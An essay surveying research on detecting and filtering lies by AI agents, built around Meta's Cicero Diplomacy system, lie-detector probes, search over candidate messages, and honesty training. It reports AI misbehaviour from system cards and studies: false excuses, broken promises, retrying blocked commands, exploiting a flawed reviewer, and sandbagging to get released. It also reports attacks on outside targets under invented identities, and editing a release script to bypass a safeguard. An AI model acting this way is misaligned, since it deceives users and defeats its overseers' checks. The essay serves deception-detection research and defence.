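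The researchers tested this detector on 1,000 of Peskov's messages, including 80 lies. They compared it with Peskov's own neural network and with Llama 3.1, a small language model by current standards. Llama either judged each message directly or checked it against the orders that Cicero's planner predicted for the sender.

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, judging directly | 0.095 | 0.551 |
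| Llama, comparing with predicted orders | 0.147 | 0.065 |
| Peskov's network | 0.263 | 0.171 |
| Value-based detector | 0.950 | 0.238 |
| Value-based detector, with proposals corrected by hand | 0.960 | 0.300 |

Llama caught more than half of the lies by flagging almost half of all the messages. Its precision was 9.5%, barely better than the 8% it would have gotten by flagging messages at random. The value-based detector flagged 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies. Its one false alarm was a promise from Germany to Russia that Germany had a reason to break but kept.

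It missed the other 61 lies. In 41 of these, it found no explicit proposal to evaluate, and none of the 41 was about moves. In a larger collection of games from Meta, which had no lie labels, human reviewers compared flagged messages with the sender's final orders and confirmed 73% of the flags. The reviewers did not search for missed lies, so recall on that collection is unknown.

Wongkamjan and colleagues wanted their detector to make a human player pause over a suspicious offer. High precision and low recall suit that purpose, because a player will soon ignore a warning that appears on every second message. A developer who wants to stop a system from lying needs high recall, even if precision is low, because the system can easily replace an honest message that the filter discards, but a lie that the filter misses reaches the listener.

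The developer also has an advantage over the listener, because Cicero's correspondence filter could compare a message with the planned move, while the listener has to guess the plan. That advantage disappears when a statement is about something outside the plan, such as a claim about another player or an invented phone call.

### Reading a language model's activations

A language model's activations may contain information about whether it is lying that does not appear in its output. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. A probe is a simple classifier, often just a weighted sum, that estimates from these numbers whether the model is lying. In principle, it could detect a lie on any subject without a separate record of the facts.

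In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained one such probe on the same statements paired with an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. They cut off the end of each statement so the probe would respond to the model's intention and not to whether the statement was true. They reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving found a fault in the code that set the probe's threshold. With the fault corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers.

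Probes also transfer badly from one kind of deception to another. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested variants of this probe on ten datasets, using Google's Gemma 2 model. They measured AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5. The standard probe averaged 0.689, and the best single probe they found averaged 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results raised the average to 0.797.

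Scores varied widely around the average. The standard probe scored 0.984 when researchers had told the model to lie in a persuasion game. It scored 0.374, worse than guessing, on questions from the MASK benchmark, which pressure a model to contradict facts it otherwise states correctly. A probe trained on instructions about lying under pressure scored 0.697 on the same questions. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that developers should choose a probe for the type of deception that worries them most.

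A probe trained and tested on different parts of the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. This suggests that the activations contain enough information to separate honest from deceptive answers in a familiar setting. But the scores may also reflect some other regularity in the datasets, and developers seldom have labelled examples of the lies a system will tell in future.

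von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for such regularities. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, which answered factual questions either as ordinary assistants or in roles such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted a false answer given in a role as a lie if the model contradicted what it said as an assistant, although some definitions would call this acting.

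Most earlier probes separated true from false answers well on Meta's Llama 3.3, with AUCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But the true answers had all followed an assistant prompt and the false ones a role-play prompt, so a probe could score well by detecting which prompt was used. When the researchers put both kinds of answer after the same role-play prompt, one probe's AUC fell from 0.901 to 0.328 and another's from 0.862 to 0.438.

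Another test made truth conflict with obedience. The model was told to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and its answer was either a correct 13 in round brackets or an incorrect 11 in square ones. Nearly every earlier probe scored below 0.5, meaning it usually rated the wrong but obedient answer as more honest. The one exception did well here but badly on other tests. Models usually follow instructions when they are truthful, so the probes had apparently learned to detect obedience.

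Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on examples that included instructions to answer incorrectly. It scored 0.976 on the role-play test and 1.000 on the tests of misleading regularities. Because they had built its training data around those regularities, the perfect scores are unsurprising, and the role-play score is better evidence of progress. They expect that other misleading regularities remain undiscovered.

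Realistic lies for testing a detector are also hard to obtain. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, note that a model trained to say something false may come to believe it, or may repeat it without any sense of lying. They therefore trained 13 models that lied even though their written reasoning showed they knew the truth. One kind of model believed that the user was a woman and used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

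They measured detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe applied as the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using the model's answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

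Another language model, which read the reasoning as well as the answer, scored 0.82 on the models trained to lie. The score partly reflects how the researchers chose those models, since they kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning.

All the detectors did better on more capable models when the models were told to lie, over a range from 2 billion to a trillion parameters. Cooney and colleagues did not test whether this also holds for lies learned in training, and none of their models had been trained to evade a detector.

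The first probe in the table still had an AUC of 0.75 on the models trained to lie, so it often ranked lies as more suspicious than honest answers. But its threshold had been set on ordinary conversations and was wrong for these models. A filter can therefore fail even when its detector can partly distinguish lies from honest answers. A developer would have to reset the threshold for each new setting, which requires labelled lies from that setting.

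### What Cicero's filter figures imply

The figures that Bakhtin and colleagues give for the correspondence filter on 1,013 test messages imply roughly these counts:

| | Discarded | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not match the plan | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Other messages | 238 | 755 | 993 |
| Total | 251 | 762 | 1,013 |

Only 13 of the 251 discarded messages were mismatches, a precision of about 5%. Filtering lowered the mismatch rate from 2% to 0.9%.

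The precision is low mainly because mismatches were rare. If *p* is the share of messages that are mismatched, *r* the filter's recall and *f* the share of other messages it discards, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

With a detection rate *r* of 0.65 and a false-positive rate *f* of 0.24, precision is 5% when 2% of messages are mismatched, but 73% when half are. Many test sets for lie detectors contain equal numbers of lies and honest answers, so a detector can look precise in a test but raise mostly false alarms in use. Cicero's filter had a balanced accuracy of about 0.70, higher than that of the probes on models trained to lie, but its task was easier.

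A mismatch may be a simple mistake rather than a lie, and a false claim about another player need not contradict Cicero's plan, so some lies would not count as mismatches. The fall from 2% to 0.9% therefore shows that Cicero became more consistent, but the effect on lying could have been larger or smaller.

### How search finds the lies that a detector misses

The 0.9% figure applies to messages that the language model generated without regard to how much sending them would gain. It would not hold for a planner that scored every message and sent the highest-scoring one.

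Suppose a planner has 100 candidate messages, and five of them are lies that score higher than every honest candidate. If the filter catches each lie with probability 0.65, independently of the others, the chance that it catches all five is 0.65⁵, or about 12%. In the other 88% of cases, at least one lie survives, and the planner sends a lie because it picks the highest-scoring message left.

In general, if *n* lies outscore the best honest message and the filter's recall is *r*, then

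chance that the planner lies = 1 − *rⁿ*.

| Lies that outscore every honest message | Recall 65% | Recall 90% | Recall 99% | Recall 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 88% | 41% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 99% | 39% | 5% |
| 500 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 99% | 39% |

A recall of 99% would be far higher than any detector described above has shown on unfamiliar lies. It keeps the risk that a lie gets through at 5% when there are five profitable lies, but with 500 of them the planner almost always finds one that passes. To hold the risk at 5% as the number of profitable lies grows, the developer has to reduce the miss rate roughly in proportion, to about one lie in 10,000 when there are 500.

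A system with a stronger planner therefore needs a more accurate detector. If developers let the system consider 100 times as many messages, a filter that used to be adequate may no longer be, even though neither the filter nor the language model has changed.

The calculation depends on some lie scoring higher than every honest message. Otherwise the planner sends the best honest message, even if lies get past the detector. Cicero was close to this situation, since its messages seem to have contributed little to its results. It also wrote from its true plan, which kept lies rare, and it never searched for the highest-scoring message.

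A system that keeps trying until something passes has a similar weakness. Suppose France accepts only messages it expects to win England's help, and 1% of those messages are honest. If the filter passes 76% of honest messages and 35% of lies, about 98% of the messages that pass are lies. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same effect for mathematical answers, showing that when correct answers are rare, wrong ones make up a larger share of the answers an imperfect checker accepts. Human experts who rechecked accepted answers found more errors on problems that had needed more attempts. Language models acting as judges underestimated how often the checker was wrong.

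### When the misses are not independent

The table's figures apply only if the detector catches or misses each lie independently. That is unlikely for five paraphrases of the same false promise. The detector may catch all of them or none, in which case the chance that the planner lies would be 35%, the same as for a single lie, instead of 88%.

The result depends on how varied the lies are. Suppose a detector always catches 99 kinds of lie and never catches the hundredth, which gives it 99% recall if all kinds are equally common. If a planner has 500 versions of one randomly chosen kind, the chance that they all get past the detector is 1%. If the kind is chosen at random for each of the 500, the chance that at least one gets past is 99%, as in the table. A planner that considers a wide range of messages is therefore likely to find the kind of lie that the detector misses.

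Cicero's filter could not catch a repeated false promise once the planned move already looked very unlikely, and it did not check promises about later turns. A planner that searched for profitable messages would keep finding these kinds of lies.

A lie's profitability can also be related to how easy it is to detect. A false promise that convinces Germany that Munich is safe should make the planned attack look much less likely. Cicero's filter tested for this effect, so the most effective lies about the current turn may be the easiest to catch. But a plausible lie may be both more profitable and harder to detect than a clumsy one, in which case the planner does worse than the table suggests.

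The same question arises when a developer checks each message more than once. Two independent checks that each catch 65% of lies would together catch 88%, but running the same program twice on the same message may just repeat the first result. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), which studies how to divide computing effort between writing answers and checking them, includes the correlation between repeated checks in its model. Extra checks help most when they rely on different evidence, such as the planned orders for one check and the model's activations for another.

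### Over-optimising an imperfect measure

Researchers have studied the broader problem as over-optimisation and reward hacking. When a program picks the candidate with the best score on an imperfect measure, it tends to pick one whose score overstates its quality. A high score usually means high quality when there are few candidates, but as the number grows, the winner is increasingly likely to have scored highest because of an error in the measure.

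*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which choosing the highest-scoring candidate from a growing pool must eventually make the real result worse. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows this happening on a set of mathematics problems. Accuracy first rose and then fell as a language model wrote more answers to each problem for a scoring model to choose from.

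Testing computer programs is much like filtering messages, because tests accept or reject each program. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had language models write solutions until one passed a standard set of tests, then used a larger set to check whether it worked. Some faulty programs passed the standard tests, as some lies pass a filter. More attempts did not make the tests stricter, so accuracy had a ceiling even with unlimited attempts.

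They then gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each faulty one that passed. The best number of attempts was often below 10, even when attempts themselves carried no penalty, because faulty programs tended to pass on the same problems that took many attempts. For a weak model and a high penalty, the best number was zero. A negotiating program could likewise do better by staying silent than by writing messages until one passes its filter.

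In these experiments, the system optimised the imperfect measure itself. A filtered planner can estimate reward perfectly and still select a lie, because reward favours lies and the filter removes only those it detects. This can happen even if the planner has no information about the detector, as long as it ranks lies above honest messages and has enough lies to choose from.

A penalty exposes the detector to search more directly, because the detector's estimate is part of the score. Suppose that a lie scores 0.05 more than the honest reply before the penalty, and that the penalty is 0.10 times the detector's estimate that the reply is a lie. If the estimate is 1, the penalty is 0.10 and the planner chooses the honest reply. If the estimate is 0.4, the penalty is only 0.04 and the planner chooses the lie. A planner with many lies to choose from will favour those with the lowest estimates,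 so a penalty can fail even on lies that the detector partly detects.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to consider fewer candidates. Suppose that 2% of the messages a system writes are lies, that every lie outscores every honest message, and that the filter catches 65% of lies. The chance that the system sends a lie is then about 5% with eight candidates, 50% with 100 and 97% with 500. Considering fewer candidates also leaves a weaker choice of honest messages, but the loss may be small. On average, the best of eight messages scores higher than 89% of the messages the system could write, and the best of 100 scores higher than 99%. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proposes a method for finding the number of candidates at which further search starts to do harm, and reports that limiting search in this way works better than taking the best of many.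 Setting that number requires a reliable measure of the real result, which for deception means trustworthy labels.

A developer can also have the system choose at random among the messages that pass the filter. In the earlier example with 100 candidates, five of them lies, a filter like Cicero's would pass about 72 of the 95 honest messages and, on average, 1.75 of the lies. A random choice among these would be a lie about 2.4% of the time, compared with 88% if the planner picks the best of them. Adding candidates does not raise the 2.4% rate as long as the proportion of lies stays the same.

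The system then gives up most of what the search could gain. A compromise is to choose at random from the better-scoring messages that pass. If the system keeps the top half, the share of lies can at most double, to just under 5%. Cicero's value-based filter kept five of eight messages, and Cicero chose among them at random, so the filter could raise the chance of sending a given lie from one in eight to at most one in five.

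Stricter thresholds catch more lies but also discard more honest messages. Cicero's nonsense classifiers show how much a developer may have to discard. On the 1,448 messages used to tune them, of which 348 were nonsense, the chosen settings caught 90% of the nonsense but flagged 63% of all messages, which implies that they discarded more than half of the sensible ones. Cicero had to write an average of 2.7 messages to get one that passed, which was manageable.

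The developers also worried that heavy filtering would leave only short, unspecific messages. The nonsense classifiers mostly avoided this, since median length fell by 7.3% in the developers' test, and by only 1.7% among messages of at least 30 characters. The problem may be worse with a strict deception filter, which can wrongly flag the claims in a frank message about Munich but has none to flag in a remark about the weather. Messages may therefore become more evasive as the threshold gets stricter.

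*From Curiosity to Caution* lowers the scores of unusual candidate answers because a scoring model is least reliable on answers unlike those it was trained on. With this change, accuracy kept improving as the number of candidates grew. The method would make a negotiating program less likely to choose a strange message because of a detector's error. It would also lower the scores of honest but new proposals, and it would do little against ordinary lies, which are common in records of human Diplomacy games.

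Finally, developers can keep the detector out of training. When a planner exploits a detector's blind spot, it affects only the current message, but training on the detector's verdicts changes what the system tends to write. Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained with imperfect checkers may learn to exploit the checkers' weaknesses. As the title of *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) indicates, training against a lie detector can make a model more honest or teach it to evade the detector. A developer who avoids such training therefore gives up a possible way to make lies rarer before any filtering, and a weak filter is tolerable only when lies are rare.

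Every message that a filtered system sends has passed its filter, so the filter's own scores will always look reassuring. To measure how often the system still lies, the developer needs a detector that played no part in choosing the messages, or people who check a sample of them against the system's plans and records.

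## Applying the approach to language-model agents

In Cicero, one component chose the moves and another wrote the messages. Most language-model agents of 2026 use a single network for both. It produces its reasoning, its instructions to software tools and its messages as one stream of text, sampling each token from a probability distribution.

Suppose such an agent is selling the bicycle with the worn brakes and tells the buyer that the brakes are fine. The agent did not choose its reply from a list of candidates, so a developer could not have removed the false one. No component estimated the sale price that the reply would lead to, so there was also no estimate from which to subtract a penalty. The agent may have reasoned in writing first, and even written that it would disclose the fault, but nothing forces the reply to agree with the reasoning.

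The agent can still favour profitable lies if its developer rewarded it for sales during training, but that preference is spread through the network's weights. To use Cicero's approach, a developer has to rebuild some of the missing parts around the network.

### Language models playing Diplomacy

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents software that lets language models play full games of Diplomacy without special training. The software describes the board in text, lists the legal orders, and keeps for each model a private diary and a rating of every other player, from enemy to ally. In the standard test, one model plays France against six copies of a small model, with three rounds of messages before each set of orders.

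The researchers tracked the promises of four models over eight games each. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o identified and classified promises in the negotiations, and another compared them with the orders that followed. The share of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi K2, and it depended heavily on the kind of promise.

| Share of promises broken | Non-aggression | Non-interference | Joint attack | Support for a unit |
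|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Mistral Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models had some grasp of strategy, keeping promises that put them at little disadvantage and breaking those that would have limited their options. Incompetence could produce much the same pattern. The models often got support orders wrong, and between 6% and 14% of their orders were invalid. They also left many units in place (58.9% of Mistral Small's orders under the basic prompt), and doing nothing is enough to keep a promise not to attack.

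The promise checker is not very reliable either. When three copies of GPT-4o judged the same 50 messages, they agreed 84% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance. The copies could also make the same mistakes. The table is therefore good evidence that these models' promises were a poor guide to their next orders, but weak evidence that the models intended to deceive. The rates also cannot be compared with Cicero's, because Wongkamjan and colleagues counted broken commitments per message.

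*The Secret Agenda* reports that Every, a company that ran language models against each other at Diplomacy in 2025, called OpenAI's o3 a "Master of Deception". o3's results were more mixed in tests by Duffy and colleagues. It beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points in games without messages but by only 0.65 in games with them, a lead small enough to be chance. The researchers think o3's good relations with its neighbours may have made it reluctant to take their territory.

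Lying did help in one experiment, where all the other players regarded Turkey as an enemy. The model playing Turkey was told to win them over by a particular method. Lies and sincere apologies both worked markedly better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. All the listeners were copies of one small model, so stronger models might be harder to fool.

Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, found that fine-tuning on human games can make language models negotiate more like people. But people lie in Diplomacy, so a developer who wanted an honest player would have to deal with the lies in the training data, as Cicero's developers did.

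Simpler games remove the doubts about competence and about what counts as a promise. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models on six standard games. In one, diners split a restaurant bill equally. For example, a cheap meal might cost $5 and be worth $8 to the person eating it, while an expensive one costs $15 and is worth $14. If four diners announce that they will order the cheap meal and one orders the expensive one instead, that diner gets $6 more enjoyment and pays $2.50 more, a net gain of $3.50. If all four do so, each ends up $4 worse off than if they had all ordered the cheap meal.

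The researchers calculated this gain for every possible set of announcements:

incentive to deviate = best payoff available if the others do as they announced − payoff from doing as one announced oneself.

On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases. In games with only two options, they deviated more than 70% of the time when doing so benefited them individually. The researchers had assigned the announcements, so the models were breaking promises they had not chosen to make. Shi and colleagues argue that models would probably also break promises they had chosen, which seems plausible, but the experiment does not test it.

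### Rejecting drafts

The closest equivalent to Cicero's filters is to check each message before it is sent. A program holds the agent's draft while a checker, often another language model, compares it with the conversation and the seller's records. If the draft contradicts the records, the program discards it and has the agent write another. After several failures, the program sends a fallback message, such as an offer to have a person answer.

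This method needs no access to a model's internals, so a developer can use it with any model. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, already applies a similar check to actions. Before a command runs outside the agent's restricted workspace, a second model called Auto-review examines it. If Auto-review classifies the command as unsafe, it blocks the command and sends the agent an instruction not to try anything substantially similar.

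OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that after such a refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 5% of runs, nearly always by retrying a similar command. In 0.3% of runs it exploited gaps in a badly configured version of Auto-review. The newer GPT-6 Astra did neither. An agent whose lie has failed a check could likewise reword it until it passes. The program could make this harder by withholding the reason for the rejection, but the agent would then have less help in finding an honest reply.

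A program that sends the first draft to pass the checker avoids the worst effect of search, because it does not rank the drafts by reward. But training may already have biased the drafts. Cicero's language model learned from human games without any reward for winning, whereas an agent rewarded for sales during training has learned to write replies that sell. Lies may therefore make up a large share of its drafts, and the checker will miss some of them.

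Cicero also shows what can happen when a system rejects all its drafts. In *AI Finds A Way*, Zijlstra recalls that when Cicero planned something the other player would dislike, its filters could reject every honest candidate as strategically harmful, and Cicero then sent nothing. The published value-based filter keeps five of every eight messages, so other filters were presumably involved. On the next turn, Cicero would quite often apologise for not seeing the player's message in time and say it would otherwise have changed its orders. People in the training games often wrote the same thing after a silence. Players frequently accepted the excuse and kept working with Cicero.

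The excuse was false and useful to Cicero. No filter tested it, because it was about the past, not Cicero's next move. A developer who uses silence as a fallback should therefore also check how the agent later explains the silence.

### Checking messages against a stated plan

A checker can compare a claim about brakes with a record, but a promise is about something that has not happened yet. For promises, a developer can make the agent produce an equivalent of Cicero's planned orders:

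1. Before writing to anyone, the agent enters its next actions in a fixed form, such as "hold bicycle 14 for this buyer until Saturday".
2. A separate run of the model receives this plan and writes the message.
3. A checker rejects the message if it contradicts the plan.
4. Ordinary software carries out the plan. It blocks any departure until the agent has entered a new plan and told everyone who relied on the old one.

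If software did not enforce the plan, an agent could enter a false one, send a promise that matched it, and then do something else. The software holds the agent to the plan it entered, even if that plan was false. The duty to give notice also covers a case that Cicero's design allowed, in which Cicero dropped a promise to England without telling England.

These rules make an agent slower and less flexible. If a better offer for the bicycle arrives on Friday, the agent has to write to the first buyer before it can accept. Some operators would find that intolerable, though an honest shopkeeper follows much the same rule.

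Treating the model's written reasoning as its plan and checking it for signs of deceit would be easier, but would have failed most of the time in the games that Shi and colleagues ran. They had GPT-5.1 read the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements and rate it from 1, for no mention of the announcement, to 5, for treating the deviation as strategy. For most of the models, the reasoning usually contained no acknowledgment that a promise was being broken. Comparing the announcement with the action caught every case, because the researchers defined a broken promise as a mismatch between the two.

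Written reasoning is also becoming less informative. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to contain evidence of misbehaviour, and that Astra can do many more tasks without written reasoning. In one test, merely telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning sometimes led it to write much less, which occasionally let it escape detection. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking reasoning, and most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests that told it to evade.

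Many of the false statements that agents make are about work they have already done, and developers can check these against a log, which is better evidence than a plan. OpenAI's test of deception in coding counts false reports of completed actions, access to tools, checks on the work, and tasks still running in the background. The software that runs an agent's tools can record all of these. If the agent reports that the tests passed, a program can look up whether the agent ran any tests and what they returned.

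The agent does not write this log, so the log is better evidence than a plan or a chain of reasoning. But it records only what the tools did. If an agent reports that the one remaining failure is unrelated to its changes, the log will not settle whether that is true.

### Putting a planner around the model

A developer could also copy Cicero's whole design, with a planner that picks an action and a language model that writes about it. Diplomacy gives the planner a complete list of legal orders and a final score to learn from. An agent for a bicycle shop might need only a short list of actions, such as lowering the price, offering a repair or disclosing a fault, but an agent told to sort out a problem with a supplier has no such list.

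A language model could supply the missing parts. One run could propose 10 actions, others could simulate the conversations that would follow, and another could score the results. The developer could then discard candidates or reduce their scores. If the system simulated five conversations of 10 messages for each action, it would write 500 messages to choose one action.

The scores would also be only as trustworthy as the model that gave them. A model trained on sales might rate a misleading reply highly for its effect on "customer confidence", and an auditor might not notice. The new planner would compare many options by their results, which is how a system finds lies that its detector misses. Adding a planner to an agent that seldom lies could therefore make it lie more.

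### Whether hand-built structure will last

Noam Brown has argued against such structure in general, although he thinks well of Cicero's. By June 2025 he was working on reasoning models at OpenAI. In the Latent Space podcast interview *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he recalled that many AI safety researchers had welcomed Cicero because it was "a very controllable system". Its developers had tied its language to specific actions, so people could see what it was trying to do. Several researchers told him that this might be a good way to make AI systems safe.

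The control covered what Cicero said about its moves better than the rest of its conversation. Brown also recalled that Cicero sometimes denied having written an earlier message when a player referred to it. The player would point out that the message was still in the chat, and Cicero would accuse the player of lying. Brown thought this happened because the language model was weak, as it was very small.

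In the same interview, he was sceptical of "harnesses", the software developers build around a model to help it with a task. "The ideal harness is no harness," he said, and he expected larger models to make most of them unnecessary. His main example was the elaborate systems that called a model many times to get it to reason. When OpenAI trained models to reason by themselves, those systems became pointless, and some made the results worse. He accepted that a harness can be worth building for the time being, but warned developers not to spend six months on something the next model might replace.

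Brown also used to think that a system needed an explicit model of the other players, as Cicero had, but he had come to believe that large models learn to model other people on their own. If he is right, a future agent may predict how a buyer will react to a lie without producing any forecast that a developer could read.

Brown's argument applies only partly to honesty filters, which it did not address. The systems that Brown expects to disappear are meant to make a model more capable, so a more capable model no longer needs them, whereas a filter stops a model from doing something it is able to do. A more capable model may tell fewer lies out of confusion, but it can still gain from lying and may be better at finding lies that work. A better negotiator would also give up more by being honest, so its operator would have more reason to want the filter removed.

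Brown's view of tools is compatible with some filtering of messages. He had no objection to a program that checks whether a chess move is legal before the model plays it, or one that simulates what a robot's movement would break. He objected to letting a model act and then take the action back, which is impossible in the real world. A sent message can't be taken back either, so it makes sense to check the draft. But Brown described the legality check as optional for the model. An optional honesty check would catch the model's mistakes, but the model could skip it when it had a reason to lie.

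OpenAI, Brown's employer, has since added structure to its most capable models. When it released Astra in September 2026, it extended monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all use of the model with tools outside the company, which it said required significant computing power. OpenAI still regards the model's own alignment as the main protection and says that nothing can substitute for it.

### Training for honesty

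Training can affect statements that a filter has no record to check against, such as Cicero's story about a girlfriend. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a training method that makes a model's dishonesty easier to detect. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed them, and mentions any doubtful decisions. A separate reward depends only on the confession's honesty, and nothing the model admits there reduces its reward for the main answer.

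In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model did not count the words reliably but wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which could fool a careless grader. It then wrote in its confession that the sentences did not have those lengths.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model might cheat on a task but not in its confession. Suppose a programming problem is so hard that an honest attempt passes the tests 10% of the time, while a trick passes them 50% of the time. Training will then favour the trick. The judge of the confession might also accept a false one 50% of the time. But admitting the trick is easy, and so is checking the admission, because the model can point to the line of code. If the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time, an honest confession earns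 more reward on average than a false one.

In one test, researchers trained a model against a judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to give answers that fooled the judge, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all its failures.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI puts the chance that the model broke an instruction and did not confess at 4.4%. The share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed depends on how often the model broke instructions. It would be about 9% if the model did so in half of the tests, and 44% if it did so in a tenth of them.

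A confession also covers only what the developer thought to ask about. In tests where a high score would prevent the model's release, confession training seemed to make the confessions worse. Barak and colleagues found that in most of these cases the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to keep its score low enough for release.

OpenAI says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it. A developer could use them for prevention by asking for the confession before sending the answer, and discarding any answer that the model admits is false. The model would then be checking its own answer with access to everything it computed while writing it, which no outside checker has. But the model confesses because confessing does not lower its reward in training. If the developer also rewarded the model when its answers passed this check, an honest confession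 would lower its reward, and the model might learn to stop confessing.

System cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, suggest that ordinary training is also making models more honest. On coding tasks that OpenAI chose to provoke dishonesty, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. When the search tool was broken, Sol failed to admit this 10 times as often. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with each model. Astra did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to in 34 tasks and Sol in 73, though these counts include many kinds of misbehaviour besides deception. A monitor flagged less serious problems, such as overstating success, much more often, in 13.6% of Astra's tasks and 19.5% of Sol's.

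Training has not eliminated false statements, however. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had both models label data in a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. When Apollo asked about the work, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction. Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs where the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare.

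Training and one paragraph of explanation together reduced the rate from 36% to no observed cases. If this improvement holds outside the test, it is larger than any detector in this field has achieved. Apollo doubts that its results show the improvement would hold. In about half of its runs at the highest level of reasoning effort, Astra wrote that it was being evaluated, and it may behave differently when it does not suspect a test.

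The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. Among other things, it invented identities to deceive the developers of a simulated software project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in only two of 500 runs. Astra's reasoning often considered what the task allowed before it went ahead anyway, so in this case a monitor that read the reasoning could have detected evidence of the problem. Astra also often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute does not yet know how much this affected its actions.

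Honesty produced by training also has to be established again for every new model. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Astra's intended successor did not meet OpenAI's safety standards. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026) cites a report in The New Stack that OpenAI's own tests found GPT-6.2 Astra twice as likely to hide coding failures as another model, though Owen could not tell which one.

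A program that compares an agent's reports with its tool log works the same way whichever model writes the reports. Developers can also use it to measure whether a new model has become less honest. Training is the better protection where there is no log or plan to check, and it makes lies rarer before any filter is applied. A developer who can use both methods has little reason to use only one.

### Who can remove the constraint

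An auditor who has Cicero's code can run messages through its correspondence filter and count how many it catches, but honesty training doesn't produce a rule that can be inspected this way.

But an explicit rule is easy to remove. Meta (2022) published Cicero's code, though researchers had to apply for access to the data. Someone who wanted a deceptive Cicero could delete the filter, or give the language model a false plan whenever the planner predicted that this would improve Cicero's results. The planner and the language model would work as before. The harm would be slight, because Cicero can only play Diplomacy and its messages had little influence on its results. A negotiating agent built the same way for real business would be more dangerous to publish.

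Building honesty into a model's weights protects it somewhat better, but not if the weights are public, because anyone who has them can train the model further. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small bargaining model, rewarding it only for good deals, and it became less honest. A business could therefore undo honesty training without meaning to, and an auditor would find no deleted line of code showing what had changed.

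A company that runs the model on its own computers can apply a filter that its customers cannot switch off, but the company can still relax the filter and may have its own reasons to do so. The person whom the filter protects usually has no control over it. For example, a bicycle shop decides whether its sales agent checks claims against the repair records, and the shop makes more money if the agent does not. The buyer cannot tell from the conversation whether the filter is on. Only someone with access to the shop's system, such as an outside auditor or a regulator, could find out.

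An agent that can edit software may also be able to edit its own constraints. In one of OpenAI's replayed tasks, a user asked Astra to release emergency changes straight from unreviewed code. A safeguard allowed releases only from the main, reviewed version, so Astra changed the release script to make an exception and then tried to use it. If the honesty filter is a file in the agent's workspace, the agent could change it in the same way. The developer should therefore run the filter on a system that the agent has no permission to change, and that system should also hold the plans and logs the filter relies on.
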